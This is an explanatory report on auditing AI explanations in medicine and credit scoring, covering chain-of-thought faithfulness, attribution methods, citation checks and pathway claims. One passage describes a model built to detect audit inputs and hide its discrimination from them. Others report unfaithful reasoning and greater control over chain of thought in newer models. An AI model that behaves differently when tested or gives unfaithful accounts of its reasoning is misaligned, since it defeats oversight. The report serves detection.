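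Zaman and Srivastava used a simpler method, which translates a model's internal numbers at each layer into the words they most resemble. Even when an explanation never mentioned the Stanford professor, the method found words related to the hint inside the model. They tended to appear near the word "answer", after words such as "however", and at the beginning of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, but finding a word inside a model doesn't prove that it affected anything.

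Researchers can test whether a model's internal numbers affect its answer by copying them from one run into another. They might run the model on a patient with a fever and then on the same patient without one, copying the numbers that seem to represent the fever into the second run. If the second diagnosis changes to match the first, those numbers carry information that affects the answer. If it doesn't, the researchers may have copied the wrong numbers, or the model may have another way to reach the same diagnosis.

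Few hospitals or banks could do this today, because it requires access to the model's internals. The most detailed methods also take a lot of computation and don't scale well to large models. Models spread their computations over many components, so changing one component can have unintended effects. Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise reasoning that didn't contribute to the answer, which would take less computation. But they acknowledge that this second model might learn superficial features of its training examples instead.

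### Newer models

None of these medical audits covers the leading models of late 2026. The strongest models tested were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the others were much smaller. The best available information on newer models comes from their developers.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful in some scenarios than a previous model's, and that the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models, although less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, but it doesn't systematically report tests of faithfulness.

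Reviewers therefore can't rely on a simple trend. The companies use different tests, so their results are not comparable, and none publishes a full set. GPT-6 Astra is a particular concern because a model that can do more without writing anything depends less on the reasoning it does write. OpenAI also reported that the model has substantially more control over its chain of thought than earlier models had. This makes a tidy explanation weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, though it doesn't mean that the model uses that control to mislead anyone.

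Outsiders can't always see a model's original chain of thought. Developers may withhold it, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. A hospital that receives only a summary can't corrupt the chain of thought and have the model continue from there. It can still remove or change facts in the prompt and add hints, and it should run these tests with the exact model and settings it uses for patients.

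### Financial reasoning

There seems to be no comparable audit of the reasons language models give for financial answers. The closest is the experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared Gemma's account of its economic forecasts with contributions they measured inside the network. The experiment covered one small model and examined the weights the model assigned to topics, not its step-by-step reasoning.

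The medical tests would transfer to finance fairly easily, although figures in a company's accounts depend on one another. Suppose a model predicts that earnings will rise "because margins widened from 10% to 12%". Deleting the 12% doesn't test this explanation if the model can still calculate the margin from profit and revenue. A reviewer would have to reduce the margin to, say, 8% by raising costs, then correct the profit and every other figure that depends on it. She would also have to rewrite any sentence in which management highlights the wider margin.

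She could then ask the model 25 times, with each version of the accounts, for the probability that earnings will rise. A probability can reveal a shift too small to change a forecast of up or down. For comparison, she should make a similar-sized change to something the explanation did not mention, such as debt. If the probability falls no further when margins shrink than when debt rises, the test gives her little reason to believe that the forecast was based on margins.

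## Checking the reasons given for a credit decision

Most credit-scoring models produce only a number, so the reasons in a refusal letter have to be generated separately, typically in four steps. The model predicts how likely the applicant is to default, an attribution method divides that prediction among the inputs, a rule picks the few inputs that counted most against the applicant, and a template or a language model puts them into words. An error at any step can produce a wrong reason, which will usually be believable because late payments, heavy debts and low income are all sensible grounds for refusing a loan.

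A hypothetical applicant has large debts and several late payments. Her predicted chance of default is 30%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%.

### Which score the letter explains

The reviewer should first check that the letter explains the score that led to the refusal. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the EU's highest court (CJEU), records that this score showed very good credit standing, so the explanation couldn't account for the refusal.

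A lender can make a similar mistake by scoring applicants with a new version of its model but calculating the reasons with the old one. Two versions can be equally accurate and still weight their inputs differently. The reviewer should therefore run the application through the system that produces the reasons and check that it also returns 30%.

Lenders refuse some applicants for reasons other than their score. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, a letter about debts and late payments would describe the applicant's score correctly but give the wrong reason for the refusal. In such cases, *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices from the US consumer finance regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires lenders to disclose the automatic factor. If an application goes through both a scoring model and a loan officer,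 the reasons have to come from the stage that the applicant failed.

The late payments might also belong to someone else with the same name. The explanation would then correctly identify what the score was based on, even though the data was wrong, and it would give the applicant her best chance of noticing the error.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and an average prediction.

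The model needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave out her debts. It replaces them with the debts of people in a comparison group, one person at a time, and averages the predictions. The table shows the average predictions for two possible groups.

| Applicant's own data used | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 14% |
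| Debts only | 16% | 24% |
| Late payments only | 18% | 20% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the first column, adding her debts raises the prediction by 6 points if they come first (10% to 16%) and by 12 points if they come second (18% to 30%). SHAP averages the two orders:

- debts: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points
- late payments: (8 + 14) / 2 = 11 points.

These add up to 20 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 30%. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. A model with 24 inputs has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of known and unknown inputs, so the software uses shortcuts or sampling.

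In the second column, her debts add 10 points in either order and her late payments add 6. Her debts are now her main problem, although nothing about her, the model or the prediction has changed. People who barely pass often have a few late payments too, so hers stand out less.

Both comparisons are reasonable, and the CFPB's commentary accepts both. It was written for scorecards that award points for each factor, and it lets lenders rank the factors by how far the applicant's points fall below the average. That average can come from all applicants or from those at or slightly above the pass mark. For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP does the same subtraction. Two lenders who chose different averages could use the same model, follow the commentary, and give the same person different main reasons. If the model had only two factors, the letter would list both, but with 24 inputs and room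 for four, one of them might be left out.

FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide from a US research organisation, warns that the choice of reference group can matter as much as the choice of method. For a refusal letter, applicants who were barely approved seem the better group, because the refused applicant wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan.

The size of a Shapley value is also easy to misread. Her debts score 9 points, but having typical debts would lower her prediction by 12 points, from 30% to 18%, which is still above the lender's limit. A typical payment record alone would lower it to 16%, also too high. She needs both changes, but she can't tell this from the scores of 9 and 11. She might spend two years paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again.

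### LIME and overlapping inputs

LIME fits a simple model, a weighted sum, to the scores that the credit model gives to many altered copies of an application. The weights are the explanation.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for anyone with three or more late payments, and the applicant has six. If the copies have between five and seven, they all get the 10 points, so late payments get a weight of about zero. If the copies have between zero and twelve, some avoid the 10 points, so late payments get a large weight. Both calculations are correct, but the second better explains why the lender refused her, while the first shows what a slightly better record would change.

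Both methods can go wrong when inputs depend on one another. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 24 inputs for each. One borrower took $25,000 over 60 months and paid $686.80 a month, while another borrowed $2,000 and paid $66.16 a month. An attribution method that mixes values from different people can create a $25,000 loan with monthly payments of $66.16, which would repay less than $4,000 over 60 months. The credit model was not trained on any such loan, so its prediction is close to a guess, yet that prediction still affects the attribution.

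The usual alternative is to fill in missing values only from people who resemble the applicant. This avoids impossible loans, but it can assign points to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses late payments and not income, but people with low incomes pay late more often. Knowing only that the applicant has a low income raises the average prediction from 10% to 14%. Knowing her late payments raises it to 20%, whether or not her income is known. Her income therefore adds 4 points if it is considered first and 0 if it is considered second, so it receives the average, 2 points. Her letter might then cite her low income, even though it had no effect on her score.

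For refusal letters, the first approach is probably safer, provided that the lender changes linked inputs such as loan size and monthly payment together.

Duplicate inputs cause a different error. The LendingClub data includes each borrower's highest and lowest FICO score, a common US credit score, and the two are four points apart in every example Geng and colleagues print. Suppose the credit score adds 8 points of risk and debts add 5. If the model uses both FICO scores equally, each gets 4 points, and debts wrongly top the list of reasons. Lenders should combine such inputs before ranking them. Geng and colleagues did this for home ownership, which their software had split into four columns, but they ranked the two FICO scores separately.

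### Who chooses among the explanations

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that popular attribution methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and that the data scientists surveyed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

A lender has its own interest in which list of reasons an applicant receives. Choosing between two comparison groups, between two ways of filling in missing values, and between combining inputs and leaving them separate is alone enough to allow eight versions of the list. A lender that looks at all eight can pick the one least likely to cause a complaint. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that when the two sides have opposing interests and no single explanation is correct, the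 side giving the explanation can choose whichever suits it.

A model can also be built to produce misleading explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a model on artificial cases, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise those cases. Their system discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged a case as artificial, so the explanations showed mostly the harmless rule.

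Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that lenders who control the explanation methods could select explanations that shift responsibility onto borrowers, or use settings that make a sensitive attribute look less influential. They want regulators to accredit independent intermediaries to examine a lender's model in a secure environment and produce standard reports for applicants and supervisors. Under their proposal, an organisation could not both help design a client's model and certify its explanations.

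Bauer and colleagues are right that an applicant can't check a credit model by herself. But they acknowledge that an intermediary with a few large clients has a reason to keep those clients happy. The intermediary would also still have to pick a comparison group. The standard report may be the more useful part of their proposal, because it would make the lender's choices visible.

Lenders can already write down the attribution method, the comparison group and the rules for combining inputs before they see any results, and then use them for every applicant. Fixed settings would not expose a system like the one Slack and colleagues built, but a reviewer can catch it by comparing the scores of real applicants who are alike in everything except the suspected factor. The system has to treat real applicants unfairly to have any effect, so it can't hide its bias from this comparison.

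### Putting the reasons into words

A letter can be wrong even when the attributions behind it are correct, as when a language model reversed three of the four factors it named in the credit rationale. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors, on two narrower tasks.

They first trained two credit models on the LendingClub loans. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then gave the language models each borrower's ranked list of factors and asked them to repeat it.

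Only one of the 3,000 answers contained an error. Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". Someone reading a refusal letter probably wouldn't notice this, but a program can catch it by rejecting any factor that isn't on the list.

The result offers limited reassurance because the instructions were to copy the names in order and add nothing, which a few lines of ordinary code can do perfectly. A lender would use a language model to write sentences. The answers contained no sentences, so the test can't show whether the model would get the direction of each factor right.

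In the second task, the language models received the borrower's details and predicted risk but no ranking, and had to identify the four factors that mattered most. One version also included two solved examples, for the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table shows how many of the four factors, on average, matched those from the credit model. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would match about 17%.

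| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

The best result amounts to about two factors out of four. Even there, GPT-4-turbo named all four correctly for only 13 of 500 borrowers.

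Some of the scores are well below chance, which is odd and may be due as much to the reference rankings as to the language models. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each input by its weight without subtracting an average. Unless they had centred the inputs first, a factor with a high value for everyone, such as a credit score, could rank near the top for every borrower. A language model picking out what was unusual about a borrower would reasonably choose other factors.

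The improvement with examples is also hard to interpret. Logistic regression tends to rank similar factors highly for different borrowers, so the language models may have learned from the examples only which factors usually come first. The study didn't test how well giving every borrower the same four factors would score, so the 51.5% doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo inferred anything about individual borrowers.

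A newer language model would probably have the same problem. It can contain a lot of information about why people default, but without access to a particular credit model, it can't determine how that model weights its inputs. If it could run the credit model on altered applications, it could be used to test this. The lender should then keep the results of those runs and treat the language model's summary of them as a draft.

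The data is also limited to loans that LendingClub made from 2007 to 2011, so it includes no applicants who were refused. Geng and colleagues point out that agreement with SHAP does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

A lender can still conclude that it shouldn't ask a language model why another model refused someone credit. The lender can use a language model to reword reasons it has already selected, if it supplies each factor's value and direction and checks that both are unchanged in the finished letter.

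### Rescoring the applicant

The reviewer can test a finished letter without SHAP or LIME. She replaces the applicant's values for the factors named in the letter with values from applicants who barely passed, then runs the credit model again. For the invented applicant, replacing both debts and late payments lowers the prediction from 30% to 14%, which is under the limit.

She should then replace an equal number of factors that the letter does not name. If, over several hundred refusals, replacing the named factors brings 70% of applicants under the limit and replacing unnamed ones brings 10%, the letters are identifying factors that affect the model's decisions. If the figures are 30% and 25%, the letters are barely better than a random choice of factors.

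Some applicants have so many problems that fixing any four would not get them a loan. For them, the reviewer should compare how far the predicted risk falls. The test also can't show whether the reasons are in the right order, and its results depend on the comparison group, as SHAP's do. Its advantage is that it uses the model that made the decision.

Checking that the SHAP scores add up to the prediction is not a substitute, because both sets of scores in the example add up correctly, and so would a set calculated with a badly chosen comparison group.

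### What US lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. According to the CFPB's commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

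This is a requirement of faithfulness, and it has little to do with plausibility. Lenders have to disclose the actual factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If a model refused someone for not buying felt pads, the lender would have to tell her so, and "insufficient income" would be a violation even though it sounds much more reasonable. (Whether the lender may use felt pads at all is a separate question.)

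Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Lenders who use a template that only names factors therefore can't misstate whether a factor was too high or too low, but applicants learn less about what to change.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that a lender can't excuse inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. A note adds that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

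The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular about the checklists that lenders use in refusal letters, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, states that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce the guidance or rely on it in the meantime.

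The circular mostly quoted rules that still apply, so less has changed than this suggests. Under an appendix to Regulation B, for example, lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the actual reason. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. They don't change the duty to give accurate reasons.

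Lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statement that they must be able to validate post-hoc explanations. They should still validate them, because a lender that has never tested its attributions has no good way of knowing whether the reasons it gives are accurate.

### What applicants in the EU can ask for

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled that this requires the company to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the result behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent the customer.

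The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The invented applicant would learn that she needed both lower debts and a better payment record. This is more useful to her than the scores of 9 and 11.

It is less clear how the customer could verify what she is told. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the calculation. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer may therefore have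 to rely on the regulator or court to check the score, and they need someone who can run the model.

These duties can also cover companies that produce scores for others. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a second right, to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. This could help applicants refused by a loan officer who used a score, because the right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and only to high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates* confirms that high-risk systems include those that evaluate people's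 creditworthiness.

The start date of the Article 86 right is less clear. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may formally apply already. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and without it the right covers few systems, if any. Lenders should probably prepare for December 2027 and not assume that applicants have no claim before then. The GDPR right already applies.

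### Interpretable scores or validated attributions

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a scorecard that adds up points. The scorecard shows how much each factor contributed, so nobody has to invent impossible loans to calculate it. A reviewer can check the reasons in a refusal letter by hand. Those reasons are also harder to manipulate, because the reviewer reads the same scorecard that produces the decision.

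The strongest argument against this is the loss of accuracy. In the study by Geng and colleagues, logistic regression separated defaulters from other borrowers much less well than XGBoost. It scored 28.8 points on the KS statistic, which measures the largest gap between the two groups' score distributions, while XGBoost scored 40.4. A less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more people who won't. An excellent explanation does little for an applicant who was refused but would have got the loan under the better model. Bauer and colleagues worry that lenders who simplify their models to avoid explaining them will exclude people without a conventional credit history.

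But lenders have more than these two models to choose from. FinRegLab describes machine-learning models with built-in limits, such as a rule that risk can never fall as the number of missed payments rises, or a cap on the depth of a decision tree. Geng and colleagues did not test one, so the accuracy gap they found doesn't show how much accuracy a lender has to lose by using an interpretable model. With a simple model, the lender still has to choose a comparison group and decide what to do with two nearly identical credit scores, and a scorecard with hundreds of overlapping inputs may be no easier to understand than a few decision trees.

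A lender can defend using a complex model with validated attributions if it has fixed the settings in advance and the reasons pass the rescoring test. It should first build the best constrained model it can and compare the two on its own recent loans. A complex model that is only slightly better isn't worth using, because it adds ways to give an applicant the wrong reason. If the complex model is much better, the lender should pay for the checks with some of the money it saves on bad loans.

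## Tracing a medical explanation to established knowledge

The reasons in a loan refusal letter only have to be true of the lender's model, but a medical explanation usually also makes claims about the body, such as that a failing heart releases a particular protein. Experiments on the model can't show whether those claims are true, so a reviewer has to look them up.

Tracing works best one claim at a time:

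1. Split the explanation into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Find a source for each claim, in the patient's record or in the medical literature.
3. Check that the source exists and supports the claim.
4. Compare the direction and size of the effect, and the kind of patients studied, with the case.
5. Check that the claims together lead from the finding to the diagnosis.

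The last step is the easiest to forget, because a reviewer who has confirmed every claim feels that she has finished.

### One explanation, claim by claim

Suppose a 70-year-old woman becomes short of breath four days after a hip replacement. A model diagnoses a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Its explanation is that her D-dimer level is 1,900 ng/mL, far above the usual limit of 500. The body produces D-dimer when it breaks down clots, and nearly all patients with an embolism have a raised level, so, according to the explanation, her result points to an embolism.

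| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her D-dimer is 1,900 ng/mL | Her laboratory record | True |
| The usual limit is 500 | The laboratory's reference range | True |
| The body produces D-dimer when it breaks down clots | A textbook | True |
| Nearly all patients with an embolism have a raised level | Studies of the test's accuracy | True |
| Her result therefore points to an embolism | Studies of patients who have just had surgery | Does not follow |

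The fourth claim is about people with an embolism, most of whom have a raised level. The conclusion needs the reverse, that most people like her with a raised level have an embolism. But surgery itself makes blood clot and raises D-dimer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 patients like her have an embolism. All 10 have a raised level, but so do 81 of the other 90. The probability that a patient with a raised level has an embolism is then

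10 / (10 + 81) ≈ 11%.

It was 10% before the test, so the test result adds almost nothing.

If her D-dimer level had been 600, the reviewer would also have had to consider her age, because D-dimer rises with age and doctors often use a higher limit for people over 50.

The diagnosis may still be right, but the explanation as written would fit nearly every patient on the ward. Breathlessness after a hip replacement is a good reason to scan her lungs, and a clot on the scan would supply the evidence that the explanation lacks.

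### Checking the citations

An explanation with references looks as if someone has already traced it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they judged a model's answers by gut feeling and that checking the references gave them a sense of security.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision. A working link shows only that the source exists. The paper cites SourceCheckup, which compared models' medical statements with the sources the models gave. The sources did not always fully support an answer, even when the links were valid and the model had searched for documents before writing.

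A chatbot's link may not lead to the source it cites. When two reviewers checked chatbots' citations about a urological condition for *Prompt matters* (2024), they had to allow for links to a different source, which might or might not contain the information, and for real sources that did not contain it. The last error is probably the most dangerous, because a quick check won't catch it.

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) measured how often citations fail to support a statement. They had GPT-4 describe what groups of genes do, then used a separate set of prompts to find papers that supported its statements. Of the 489 citations, 106 (22%) did not clearly support the statement. They checked only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may support the statement in the main text.

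GPT-4 wrote its statements before the system looked for papers, so it did not base them on those papers. The system also searched with keywords taken from the statements, which tends to return papers that agree with them. A reviewer should also search for the finding without the diagnosis. A search for "D-dimer" and "pulmonary embolism" will mostly return support for the explanation above, while a search for "D-dimer" and "hip replacement" will show what is wrong with it.

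Four scientists also checked 403 of GPT-4's sentences and could verify every fact in 88% of them. This is fairly good for a single sentence, but an explanation usually needs several. If each sentence independently has an 88% chance of being verifiable, the chance that five of them all are is

0.88⁵ ≈ 53%.

Models may also express a different level of certainty than their source does. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that Du and colleagues found that models preserved the original diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. A radiologist's "possible pneumonia" can become "pneumonia" in the explanation, and a reviewer who searches the radiologist's report only for the word "pneumonia" will find it and can miss the change.

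The reviewer should save the original answer with its references because, as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes, the same prompt may not produce the same output again.

### Evidence that a model should have doubted

A long explanation can contain dozens of claims, so a hospital may want to use a language model to check them. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect evidence that makes no sense. To build their dataset, MedCounterFact, they took 203 questions about the effects of treatments, along with the clinical trials that answered them, and replaced each treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance.

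The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the false treatments raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model planned how to compare the "ladder" group of an HIV trial with the standard group. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, absorbable material. There were exceptions, such as a model that questioned a trial's validity because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment.

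Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions were about what the studies showed, so a model that reports this accurately has done what the user asked. Accepting a made-up name is also a minor failure at most, since new drugs have strange names. But a doctor asked to summarise a trial of ladders would mention that something was wrong. The researchers do not claim to know exactly when models should point out a problem.

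A model that checks claims against supplied documents may therefore confirm that a document contains a claim without flagging the claim as absurd. Mo and colleagues gave two small models warnings about implausible evidence, which helped only a little. A hospital can test its own checking model by changing the treatment in a few cited abstracts and counting how often the model flags the altered claims. The nine models tested do not include the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

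### What a rubric can add

Tracing can't find what an explanation leaves out. The D-dimer explanation never mentions the hip operation, and the reviewer could confirm its first four claims without learning that the operation happened. A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, can reveal such gaps. For example, R-IDEA, a rubric for doctors' admission notes, covers the summary of the case, the possible diagnoses, the reasons for the leading one, and the alternatives. An explanation that omits the operation and the possibility of pneumonia should lose marks.

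The survey of rubrics divides clinical reasoning into six parts:

- summarising the patient's problem
- combining records from different times
- responding correctly when a fact changes
- choosing between diagnoses and treatments
- expressing the right amount of uncertainty
- giving reasons that produced the answer.

None of the rubrics and benchmarks in the survey covers all six. They best cover the summary and the choice of diagnosis, but they mostly score what a model writes rather than how it reached the answer. MedR-Bench, for instance, compares a model's written reasoning with reasoning derived from published case reports.

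A high total score can also hide a serious omission. The survey describes an experiment by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. The experiment used only five cases, all deliberately difficult, so these percentages may not apply to routine work. Still, a reviewer should not let points on easy criteria make up for a missed emergency. The survey proposes capping the total score when an answer omits something critical, but nobody has yet validated its proposed rubric.

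Language models can do the scoring, but it is easy to overrate their agreement with one another because some of it happens by chance. If two graders each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. An audit of 21 models used as graders found that simple agreement rates were 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

### Symptoms that settle a diagnosis

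Clinicians treat some findings, alone or in combination, as enough to make a diagnosis. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) compares these critical symptoms with abductive explanations of the model's decisions. An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's features that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee.

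The imaginary pneumonia model from earlier needs at least two of four signs, one of them a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all four, any two are enough, so there are six abductive explanations, three of which include the shadow. Suppose clinicians consider the shadow sufficient by itself. Under Sonna and Grastien's strict definition, the model's reasoning doesn't match the clinicians', because every abductive explanation would have to include the shadow. Under their relaxed definition, it does match, because only one explanation has to include it.

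The relaxed definition seems too lenient. Even the pairs that include the shadow need a second sign, so the model would miss a patient who had only the shadow. A reviewer can test this by keeping the shadow, switching off the other signs and checking whether the diagnosis stays the same.

Sonna and Grastien applied the strict definition to small models trained on public datasets. On breast cancer data, the best model's reasoning matched established knowledge in about 14% of critical cases, although every model diagnosed all of those cases correctly. On heart disease data, the best model's reasoning matched in more than 94% of critical cases.

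However, we can learn little about clinicians from these percentages, because the researchers took the critical symptoms from patterns in the training data. Their rule for breast cancer requires cell nuclei with few indentations, which looks backwards, since irregular nuclei are usually a warning sign. The researchers may have swapped the labels for benign and malignant. The method is worth using, but clinicians should choose the critical symptoms.

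### When a match with a known pathway is empty

Models that use genetic data often produce a list of important genes, which researchers try to explain by naming a biological pathway. Two public databases, KEGG and Reactome, list the genes in each known pathway. If either database includes the named pathway, the explanation may seem traceable.

*PathGround* (Ye, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and 229 lists of genes drawn mostly from known pathways. GPT-4.1 had to name three to five pathways for each list without looking anything up. Ye then checked whether each pathway existed and whether enough of the listed genes belonged to it. The pathway had to include at least three of the listed genes, and the overlap had to either pass a statistical test or make up at least 8% of the list. For comparison, Ye also scored randomly chosen pathway names and the output of a standard statistical method.

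| Source of the pathway names | Pathway exists | Genes support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the databases | 100% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard statistical method | 100% | 97.9% |

A reviewer who only looks up the name would approve every random answer. Nor can a reviewer identify unsupported claims by their cautious wording, because GPT-4.1 used it in 93.8% of its unsupported claims and 91.2% of its supported ones.

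One list contained 15 genes from the citric acid cycle, which cells use to release energy, and a few genes involved in immune signalling. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling", a real immune pathway that includes only two of the listed genes. Suppose a diagnostic model used this list and explained that the patient probably had lupus, because interferon signalling is overactive in many people with that disease. The link with lupus is well established, but most of the listed genes are involved in releasing energy, and viral infections also activate interferon signalling.

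The 70.8% depends on the cut-off. It rises to 84.6% if two shared genes are enough and falls to 49.9% if five are necessary. GPT-4.1 may also have added weak answers because it had to give at least three. This can't be the whole reason, since the statistical method gave five for each list and nearly all were supported. (That method chooses pathways by their overlap with the list, so it was bound to score well.)

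A quick check is to shuffle the genes and ask again, because their order has no meaning. When Ye shuffled the genes, GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways in only 27% of tests.

Even three shared genes can be a coincidence. Ye's databases contain 12,120 genes and 1,907 pathways. If someone picks 20 genes at random, the probability that at least three belong to a particular pathway of 200 genes is about 0.4%. That is small for one pathway. But if all 1,907 pathways were this size, the expected number with at least three matches would be

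1,907 × 0.0041 ≈ 8.

Real pathways vary in size, and many are smaller, so the actual number would differ. But anyone who searches a whole database and reports only the best match needs to correct for the number of pathways searched.

Hu and colleagues tested how models explain random sets of genes. GPT-4 named no function for 87% of the random sets, but named one with medium or high confidence for 98% of the real sets. Two other models, Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct, often gave confident answers for random sets. The prompt told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if they could find no common function, which probably helped GPT-4. A reviewer should always give a model the option to answer that there is nothing to explain.

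### Networks built on known biology

Some researchers try to make models traceable by building known biological pathways into them. In P-NET, a model that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread, each artificial neuron represents a gene or a pathway, and the connections follow the Reactome pathway database. If a neuron has a large effect on the prediction, the gene or pathway it is labeled with serves as the explanation.

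In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared 15 such networks with versions that had the same number of connections, placed at random. The random versions did better in three cases, and the other twelve showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that pathways help mainly by limiting the number of connections, which makes a network easier to train on data from few patients.

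The random networks also highlighted features with known links to tumours. Such features made up 20 of the 100 that mattered most to the random version of one cancer model, compared with 21 in the original. Finding these genes is therefore no evidence for the pathways. The genes may still predict cancer, because both versions learned from the same patients. Even the 21 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the model's features have known links. If a fifth of them do, 100 features chosen at random would include about 20.

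Real connections sometimes help. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024), a network with the true connections performed 24% better on average than randomised ones (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%). In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (2026), shuffling the connections increased one measure of error, mainly for two of the four cognitive tests, but the pattern differed on another measure. So a reviewer can't assume that real connections help or that they don't, and should ask for the comparison on the model she is reviewing.

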